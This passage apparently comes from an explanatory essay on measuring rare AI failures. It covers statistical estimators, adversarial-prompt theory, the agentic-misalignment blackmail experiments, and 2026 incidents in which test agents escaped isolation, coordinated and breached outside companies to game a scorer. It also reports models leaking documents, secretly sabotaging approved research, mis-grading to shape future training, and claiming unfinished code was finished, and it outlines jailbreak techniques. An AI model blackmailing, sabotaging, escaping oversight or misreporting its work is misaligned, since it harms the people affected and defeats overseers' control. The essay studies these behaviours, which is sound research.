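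They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial mixes of inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, and picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find nothing.

One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If $S(x)$ is the chance that the search produces input $x$, then

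$$\bar p = \sum_x S(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{S(x)}\,p(x)$$

This identity lets a tester count failures found by adversarial search toward the average failure rate. If the search is a million times as likely as ordinary use to produce a failing input, that input counts as a millionth of a failure. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if the tester can compute the ratio. They could compute it in their experiment because they had built the mix of inputs themselves. But nobody can write down $D(x)$ for the messages that people send to a chat assistant, and many jailbreak searches have no known $S(x)$ either.

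The other group of methods estimates the probability of failure without searching for a failing input. One method records the activations from the 65,536 runs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

The search methods did better overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case in which they would fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. No search could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A tester may therefore be able to estimate a failure's rate without having an example of it.

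Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question Wu and Hilton's comparison. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found nothing and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, but a developer testing a real model wouldn't have those rates.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into steps. For example, it can treat an event with a chance of 1 in 100 million as eight successive steps that each have a chance of 1 in 10. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, which tended to be too high, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score heavily penalized underestimates,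 the recombination method did better because of its upward bias. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer that method.

All of this work used the same three small models and single tokens. Applying it to a conversation with a large model would require a defined mix of realistic inputs and a test for harm in whole answers.

### What the Wolf theorem proves

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) states in its abstract that for any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there are prompts that can trigger it. This theoretical result seems to make much of the measurement of rare failures unnecessary, but its formal statement requires more than a non-zero chance of the behaviour.

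Wolf and colleagues give every text a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w P_- + (1-w) P_+$$

The weight $w$ of the bad component $P_-$ can be tiny but must be above zero. A second assumption is that $P_-$ stays bad, with an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ whatever text comes before. The third is that the components remain distinguishable. After any text, a sentence drawn from $P_-$ must have a higher log-likelihood under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average.

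The core of the argument fits in a few lines. After the model has read a text $s$, the odds on the bad component are

$$\frac{w_s}{1-w_s} = \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If someone drew $n$ sentences in a row from $P_-$, the logarithm of the last factor would average more than $n\beta$. At least one text of $n$ sentences must reach that average, and it raises the log-odds by more than $n\beta$. With enough sentences, $w_s$ gets as close to 1 as we like, and the model's average score then falls to about $\gamma$ or lower.

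Suppose the bad component has a weight of one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.5. The log-odds start at about −13.8, so 28 sentences are enough to make the two components equally likely. If safety training cut the weight to one in a trillion, it would take 56 sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that better-aligned models need longer adversarial prompts, and that limiting conversation length could protect them.

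The theorem doesn't apply to Model C because none of the model's components stays bad. Model C has a non-zero chance of failing, but no input makes failure more likely. Wolf and colleagues support the mixture idea with evidence that language models infer a writer's character from text. This evidence makes it plausible that later training leaves some bad characters in place, but not that one of them stays bad after every possible text.

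The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the text, which could be long and strange and might never occur in ordinary use. The proof concerns the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't cover a separate filter that screens the answer before the user sees it.

### What the cost of a search reveals

If nearly every model has some bad input, then by Kaur's reasoning, finding one reveals little about a particular model. The effort needed to find one is more informative because it varies from model to model.

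If a tester drawing ordinary requests at random needs about 10,000 to find one that fails routinely, such requests make up about 1 in 10,000. The tail method estimates how many draws a larger search would need without running it. On the fitted line in the worked example, a request that fails half the time would turn up about once in 47 million. If the top 0.1% of requests had reached a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would be once in 47 billion, so estimates this far beyond the test are very rough.

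For repeated attacks, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate the attack success rate itself. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of yielding to one attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still hold out then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If a share $F_n$ holds out after $n$ attempts, the share after $N$ attempts is

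$$F_N \approx F_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted curve. Suppose that two models each give way on 40% of requests within 100 attempts, but $a$ is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other. After 1,000 attempts the rates would be 76% and 52%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

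They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks or models by a single success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. The fitted values hold only for the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them.

The cost of a search also depends on the method. Jones and colleagues compared two models that wrote attacks, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much to run as the other. In some cases the cheaper model found worse failures on the same budget because it could try many more inputs. Their forecasts picked the better attack writer 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. A better search method can suddenly make a failure easy to find even if the model under attack hasn't changed. A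 report of a successful attack is therefore most useful if it includes the method, the attacker's access to the model, the computation used and the number of failed attempts.

How much a failure found by search shows about ordinary use depends on the kind of input as well as the amount of searching. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss failures if it searches the wrong kind of input. Angell and colleagues' 25 plain rewordings are much stronger evidence about ordinary use than such rare failures, because the search was very short and people could easily have written any of them.

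## Staged dilemmas for agents: the blackmail experiment and its critics

Tests of agents often need more than a reworded request. They may include an invented employer, an inbox full of messages and a reason to misbehave. Researchers write these scenarios and revise them until the model misbehaves, so they are products of adversarial search, although they aren't jailbreaks because nothing in them asks for harm or disguises a request.

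The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). The researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it could read every message and send its own without approval. Its standing instructions told it to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was hiding an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a more global outlook. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models and counted how often each model tried to blackmail the executive.

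They also tested separately the two possible motives, the threat of replacement and the goal conflict. In one version, the company still planned to replace the model, but the model had no assigned goal and its successor had the same priorities. In another, set at a military contractor, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, but the model faced no threat of replacement. A supposed competitor then asked it for secret documents.

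| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat alone | Leak, goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from one run of Llama 4 Maverick. Finding a secret was therefore not enough to make the models blackmail people.

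GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed the executive about equally often in the full scenario. Without the assigned goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, while DeepSeek-R1 still did so in two thirds of runs. If variety of circumstances matters to a disposition, as Vetter argues, DeepSeek-R1 has the broader disposition to blackmail. Claude Opus 4's rate of leaking documents also varied with the assigned goal, from 2% to 84% across eight goals. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

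### How the researchers arrived at the scenario

The researchers developed the prompts on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, revising them repeatedly to make those two models more likely to misbehave. They also wrote the emails to rule out harmless alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

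Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate was measured on a prompt selected by a search, so it isn't an average over the situations an office agent would normally meet. Nobody had tuned the prompts to Google's models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% rate shows that a scenario built to make one company's models fail also works on another's. This suggests a weakness that many models share. A low rate may only mean that nobody searched for prompts that make that model fail. For example, a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%.

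Anthropic pointed out that the scenario also places a few important facts close together, which may distort the result through a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The name comes from the rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model may use the affair because an affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

### Apes, actors and contrived plots

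A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers had been thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

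Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory, and language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows a model can produce such behaviour but reveals little about its propensity to do so, because nobody knows whether it would do the same in a less contrived setting. They also attribute some of the alarm to the cover story, since nobody would call a model a threat to humanity for wavering between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

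Some of these criticisms apply to the blackmail experiment more than others. The critics illustrate the problem with anecdotes using a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player is cheating, so we need to know whether it happens repeatedly. In this scenario it did, since the model resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The experiment also had controls, which showed that threats and conflicting goals caused the behaviour. It lacked a control for the drama of the plot, such as a version in which the same conflict of goals led to a harmless breach of the rules.

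The most interesting argument from Summerfield and colleagues is that a model's conduct when it plays a role in a fictional scenario may reveal little about its conduct elsewhere, just as a good actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to betray his friends offstage. However, an agent with an email account can do real harm while playing a role. If it treats a real inbox as the opening of a thriller and sends the threat, the recipient is still a victim of blackmail. The actor comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that the model wants to survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would send the threat.

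Defenders of staged tests can also reply that a rare scenario still shows what the model does when the scenario arises. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, noting that unlikely situations become more likely as companies deploy more agents. Suppose agents handle ten million office tasks a day and one task in a million resembles the scenario. A blackmail rate of 96% would then produce nearly ten cases a day. If only one task in a billion resembled it, the same rate would produce about one case every 100 days. The experiment can measure the blackmail rate but not how often the situation arises, which affects the number of cases far more.

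The reply also assumes that the model would behave in the real situation as it did in the staged one. Real offices usually offer the alternatives that the researchers removed, and Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. One change to the scenario cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 80% to 0%. A staged result is good evidence about the close variants that the researchers also tested, and weaker evidence about real situations that differ more from them.

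### Why Claude did it, and what changed

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gave Anthropic's explanation. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model trained this way faced an ethical dilemma as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. If so, the cause is similar to that of harmful answers in rare languages, where the model's abilities extended further than its safety training.

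They tested the idea by changing the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI wasn't called Claude. They also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. That is only half of the explanation, because the gap in Anthropic's own training let that text affect the models.

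This account supports the critics who called the behaviour role-play. It also makes the role-play look more worrying, because a business that builds an agent on Claude may well give the agent another name.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, was just as effective. It also improved the model's score on a broader automated audit, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's response to one kind of scenario.

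Anthropic's shorter public account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did, much as KataGo remained vulnerable to other rings after training on particular ones. Later Claude models didn't train on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of their dispositions, although the scenario has been public since 2025 and a newer model may recognise it.

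Outside Anthropic, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a replication of the blackmail and document-leaking scenarios in which none of 48 runs ended in harm. Each combination of model, scenario and prompting style had only three runs, and a model that misbehaved 20% of the time would pass all three about half the time. Some blackmail runs also hit the length limit before the model finished, though its reasoning was heading towards refusal. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

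### New scenarios, and a better control

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used the auditing tool Petri to search for such scenarios in invented workplaces. In one, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes stepped in without permission and told the team.

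Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for failures and tuned the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Still, Opus 4.5 interfered openly in eight runs and secretly in none. Because the search targeted Opus 4.5, its lack of secret sabotage is more informative than the same result from a model the researchers had barely tried to provoke.

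Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Developers use language models to grade other models' behaviour, and those grades can feed into training. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions for ethical reasons, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. They then changed one sentence about what would happen to the grades.

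When the sentence said that future models would learn to avoid any behaviour graded as non-compliant, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74.4% of the time. The rate fell to 3.3% when the sentence said they would learn to avoid behaviour graded as compliant. Each figure comes from 90 attempts on the same transcripts, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct grade 92.2% of the time even under the first sentence, so much of the failure depended on the original definition leaving room for interpretation. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models often consider morally important, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are reliable graders.

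Automated grading is an ordinary use of a language model, so this scenario is much more likely to arise than the one in the blackmail experiment, which involves an affair and a countdown.

### Behaving well for the test, or playing along

A staged scenario is always a test, and a model may respond to that fact. Suppose it takes the scenario for a test with probability $q$, and let $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ be its rates of misbehaviour when it believes each. The measured rate is then

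$$p = q\,p_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{real}}$$

The measured rate understates the real risk if the model hides bad behaviour during tests ($p_{\text{test}} < p_{\text{real}}$), and overstates it if the model plays the villain because it recognises a story ($p_{\text{test}} > p_{\text{real}}$).

The blackmail study found some evidence that a model hides its willingness to blackmail when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and asked it to work out which before acting. It judged the situation to be a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it said "test" and 55.1% of those where it said "real".

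The gap is large, but its cause isn't clear. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, and whatever led the model towards blackmail in a given run may also have led it to call the situation real. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's written reasoning may not match what drove its choice. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict, compared with at least 86% when nobody asked whether it was in a test. Asking that question can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal.

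There is less evidence that models were playing along. In the research-sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work more often than any other model, and it also mentioned a possible evaluation most often, in 12 of 20 runs. But it secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

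Making Petri's audits more realistic left most models' rates of misbehaviour about the same, as described earlier, so the two effects may often be small or cancel out. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The paper also describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who altered a model's activations to weaken its evaluation awareness and found that it then behaved more as it does in deployment. This is better evidence than a model's stated belief that it is being tested, because the researchers control which runs receive the change.

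### Agents that left their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026, agents caused real harm in tests that nobody had designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

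OpenAI let outsiders examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were looking for data held by Hugging Face that might reveal how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway. They realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought the information would help the group.

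According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to a training run in which complex forms of cheating became more common and the training then reinforced them.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the number of runs reviewed as 141,006, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the tests were meant to be isolated and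 fictional, and that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Their situation was the reverse of the blackmail scenario, because they had reason to think a real target was part of an exercise.

### Kind, motive and rate

The staged tests did anticipate the general kind of failure, in which an agent recognises a rule and breaks it to achieve something. In the blackmail study, models often acknowledged that their actions were unethical and went ahead, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The tests also anticipated one of the conditions, because researchers had deliberately removed every legitimate way for the model to reach its goal, and OpenAI's impossible tasks did the same by accident. The closest real counterpart to blackmail occurred outside any test. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal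 attack on a volunteer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

OpenAI's agents had a different motive, which was to pass the test. Nobody had threatened to replace them, and their assigned goal didn't conflict with a new company strategy. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt in order to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation. The blackmail study had named threats and goal conflicts as sufficient causes, without claiming they were the only ones. Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked because they knew they were in one.

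The staged results couldn't have predicted how often this would happen. During the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, a share similar to Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate. But these agents influenced one another, so they are far from 533 independent trials. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share of them found the board. As in the office example, the behaviour was very common once the situation arose, but it was hard to know how often the situation would arise.

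The attack also surprised one of the three investigators, who calls it an "absolutely wild incident" in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training, which was a more direct warning than the staged tests. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed.

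## Do jailbreaks show misalignment? A dispute from 2025 and 2026

AI researchers disagree about whether a jailbroken model's behavior counts as misalignment, meaning that the model's aims differ from the ones its developers intended. A jailbroken model does what somebody asked, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

A February 2026 forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that jailbreaks do show misalignment, and specifically inner misalignment. In inner misalignment, training rewards the right behaviour, but the model learns something else that gives the same results in training and different results elsewhere. In outer misalignment, training rewards the wrong behaviour. The post argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models pick up human values from their training data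 fairly easily because people express those values everywhere. It names Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope among the optimists.

### A simple rule and cheap disguises

The argument considers only requests that are plainly wrong, such as one for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. A model should follow the simple rule of not helping people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. This rule appears throughout the training data and developers reinforce it heavily, so if alignment came by default, this should be among the easiest parts. However, developers also want models to answer a novelist's question about poisons, so a model has to learn the boundary between the two kinds of request, which is harder than learning the rule itself.

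The next premise is that the model knows the request is bad. A model that has read so much of the internet could guess that people would disapprove, and the post adds that models apparently know this even while jailbroken. Most of the argument depends on this premise, because without it a jailbreak could be a simple mistake. The Go program KataGo loses to opponents who build rings of stones, but nobody concludes that it has an aim other than winning. A footnote in the post rejects the comparison with mere lack of robustness, saying that language models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The post does not measure what models know when they break it.

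The post also rules out a fault in the training signal, because nobody who rated answers would have marked a nerve agent recipe as good. That is probably right for requests in English, but it may be wrong for rare languages, where Shen and colleagues found that the model scoring Llama 2's answers could barely distinguish good answers from harmful ones.

Finally, simple changes to the form of a request still defeat refusals. People translate the request, put it in the past tense, encode it, place it inside a data file, add hundreds of invented examples of compliance, or escalate over many messages. A person who understood the rule would recognise a dangerous recipe in any of these forms. When developers patch one trick, others appear, and attackers break newly released models within days. Some of these tricks have become less effective. Translation alone seldom worked on the commercial models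 that Marx and Dunaiski tested, but attacks spread over several messages still worked.

The post concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce correct refusals on inputs like those in training. This describes the refusals well, but whether it also counts against alignment by default depends on how likely jailbreaks were under that view. Suppose that, under the pessimistic view, there was a 60% chance that people would still be jailbreaking models in 2026. If the chance was 10% under alignment by default, jailbreaks are six times as likely under the pessimistic view, and someone who began undecided between the two should now be about 86% confident in the pessimistic one. If it was 50%, they should be only about 55% confident. The optimists' replies are, in effect, reasons to think jailbreaks were never unlikely under their view.

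### Was the assistant deceived?

One commenter on the post objected that being fooled doesn't make someone misaligned, and gave the example of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation. Another replied that Ender had a false belief, whereas a jailbroken model usually doesn't. We would call a person unethical if they let someone talk them into murder, without threats or rewards, while knowing that it was wrong.

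In a longer defence of the objection, one writer points out that many jailbreaks tell the model a false story. The attacker may pose as a grieving relative who only wants to hear familiar words again. If the story were true, the attacker would already know the dangerous information, and repeating it would do no further harm. The writer argues that the model reasons soundly from what it has been told but is gullible: "It's still aligned, it's just been conned." The writer adds that a moral excuse would make no difference to a model that had not taken in some moral system.

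The counter-reply is that other jailbreaks contain no story. Automated searches produce strings of nonsense that couldn't make a model believe anything, and a harmful request translated into Zulu contains no lie. The defender accepted that both kinds exist and suggested that collections of jailbreaks from real use could show which is more common. Whichever is more common, jailbreaks that persuade with a story are evidence that the model has moral views, and those without one show that something other than deception can defeat those views.

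A third possibility is that the model supplies the false story itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after further training on harmless maths or coding problems, reasoning models sometimes invented innocent assumptions about the user and then complied with a harmful request. This weakens the claim that the model's values are intact and only its facts were wrong, because nobody had misled it. But it also fits the defender's point that the model needs an excuse. People who rationalise usually know the rule they are getting round, and we don't normally regard rationalising as a full defence.

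### Did another character answer?

In another reply, a commenter argued that "aligned" and "misaligned" describe agents, which want things, and not a language model, which can simulate many agents with different wants. On this view, when a jailbreak assigns a new character, the helpful assistant keeps its values but is no longer the one answering. The commenter compared asking whether a language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. They also counted attacks that use hundreds of invented examples or gradual escalation as changes of character, although nobody has yet shown this for the many-example attack.

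Andreoletti, who probably wrote the post, accepted that it makes more sense to talk about alignment at the level of characters, but answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, because users never interact with the assistant separately from the model that produces it. In terms of characters, alignment by default implies that developers can easily train an aligned character and easily make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. Andreoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence against easy dominance and, less confidently, as evidence against easy training of an aligned character, though only weak evidence because some jailbreaks work without changing the character.

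The commenter largely conceded the point about dominance, noting that dominance also fails in long emotional conversations with vulnerable people. The commenter also cited Lu and colleagues' work on persona drift as progress. That work supports both sides. Holding models near the assistant end of the axis stopped many persona jailbreaks, which suggests that a change of character was part of the cause, but many others still succeeded.

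For estimating harm, Andreoletti has the stronger argument, because a dangerous recipe is just as dangerous when a different character wrote it. On the proportion view, too, the disposition belongs to the model, since the model is what receives the full range of inputs. The idea of separate characters matters more for choosing a remedy. If the assistant character's values are sound, developers should work on keeping the model in that character. If they aren't, the model will still give way to jailbreaks that work without drawing it out of character.

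### Is a jailbreak only misuse?

Pope and Belrose had argued earlier that jailbreaks don't show AI to be hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control an AI. On this view, the problem, if there is one, is that a person is misusing a tool, and the remedies for misuse are different from those for a machine with aims of its own.

One counter-reply is that the developer trained the model to refuse and it didn't, so it is out of line with the developer's wishes even if it fits the user's. A defender could answer that by this standard a knife is misaligned whenever a buyer does something with it that the manufacturer dislikes. But developers, unlike knife makers, try to make their product refuse, and they describe that training as part of making models safe.

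The parties are partly arguing about different claims. Pope and Belrose have a good answer to the claim that a jailbroken model is pursuing secret goals, since the model is doing what a human told it to. Their answer doesn't address the February post's claim, which is that developers can't reliably install even a simple rule. That claim might still matter to someone who fears an AI takeover, because developers would use similar training to install the rule against taking over.

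The models that Yong and Bach studied complicate the misuse reply but don't refute it. The user asked for something harmful, which is misuse in the ordinary sense, but the models reasoned their own way past their safeguards without the user steering them. The reply is weakest when the user asks for nothing harmful, as in the computer-use failures described at the start. But those failures aren't jailbreaks, so they are evidence of some other fault and don't show that jailbreaks reveal it too.

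### Is it confusion that better models will outgrow?

In late 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that current techniques were already aligning language models with what their developers intend. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a forum post written soon afterwards, sums up his view of jailbreaks as "temporary confusion rather than fundamental misalignment". He thinks a jailbreak confuses a model about how to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, but doesn't turn it evil. He expected the problem to fade as models became more capable.

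The evidence he cited for this prediction was mixed. FAR.AI, the institute behind the Go attacks, had found that without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. Larger models learned faster from training against attacks, but for every model studied, adding compute to the attack helped more than adding compute to the defence. FAR.AI thought that larger models trained in this way might give the defence an advantage in the long run. Garriga-Alonso called the overall result roughly a draw.

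The Go program KataGo is a reason not to count on ability alone to remove such failures. It played far better than any human but still misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, and the weakness came back in new forms after its developers trained it on ring positions. The weakness lasted for years, but it was still confusion, and KataGo's aim never changed. The Go results therefore support Garriga-Alonso's view that a failure under attack can come from confusion rather than a different aim, but they count against his view of how quickly such failures go away.

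Garriga-Alonso's critics mostly relied on evidence other than jailbreaks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that researchers have definitely encountered inner misalignment, for example in models that learned to cheat on training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. He adds that the reasons to expect the problem to be hard lie in how future models will be trained, so researchers haven't encountered them yet. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) bases its case on what it calls apparent-success-seeking, in which a model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It doesn't claim that this amounts to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. Several people who replied directly to Garriga-Alonso also described failures in ordinary work, such as invented quotations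 and unfinished code that a model reported as finished.

Most of the replies above don't apply to these failures, because nobody deceived the model or prompted it to play another character, and the user wanted the work done properly. The model may still have been confused, and people in the discussion disagreed about whether an invented quotation is a lie or a mistake.

### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

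A year before the February post, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak had raised the same difficulty as a problem for testing. *Eliciting bad contexts* (January 2025) describes an agent that behaves well in context A and, in some sense, knows of a related context B in which it would behave badly, for example by inserting a flaw into a program. They wanted a method for finding B given A. Testers can easily check a candidate by running the model on it, but finding one is hard, and the three thought it would require access to the model's internals. None of the approaches they listed worked yet.

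One use of the search would be to test a model that monitors another for attacks. Its operators would want to know which inputs would make it stay silent, including an innocent-looking action that contains a hidden instruction to let an attack through. But if every jailbreak counts as a bad context, the search will always find something, even in a model that isn't misbehaving in any interesting sense. Irving, Bloom and Korbak thought there was a sensible notion of bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks, but that it would be subtle to define.

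A commenter argued that a definition of inner misalignment is meaningless if a single context with a bad result is enough to meet it, since every model would then be misaligned. The commenter reasoned that, with enough optimisation over its input, any language model will produce whatever the optimiser wants. A model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. According to the commenter, published scaling laws indicate that someone who can set those numbers freely at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Choosing real tokens is a weaker attack but can still succeed.

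The commenter proposed looking at the course of the output instead. Every possible context is coloured red if the model responds badly there, blue if it responds well and grey otherwise. A model that produces one bad word and then recovers enters a red context only briefly. The worrying model goes from one red context to the next as it adds its own words to the input, as an agent carrying out a plan to seize power would. The commenter admitted that this definition might still include some jailbreaks.

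Irving agreed with the problem and thought that the proposal was only part of the answer, because it considers outputs alone. A strong jailbreak might throw a model into a lasting red region without showing that the model intends anything bad. Such an event could still be a catastrophe. But he thought we could still meaningfully call an AI unlikely to reach such a region "of its own accord" when its inputs aren't adversarial. In the notation used earlier, this asks for a small value of

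$$\sum_x D(x)\,\Pr[\text{sustained bad output} \mid x]$$

for any mix $D$ that nobody has chosen in order to make the model fail. Irving is asking about an average over innocent inputs, whereas the commenter's objection concerns the maximum over all inputs.

The average can also hide a fault, because the context that triggers it can be innocent but rare. Qureshi, summarising research by Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and harmful seafood recipes. It generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the prompt had nothing to do with food. Such a prompt isn't a jailbreak, since anyone might mention the sea. If one message in 1,000 does so and the model misbehaves in half of those cases, the average is 1 in 2,000, which a developer might accept as "unlikely". Users will still encounter the fault, and a tester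 who thought to mention the sea would find it quickly.

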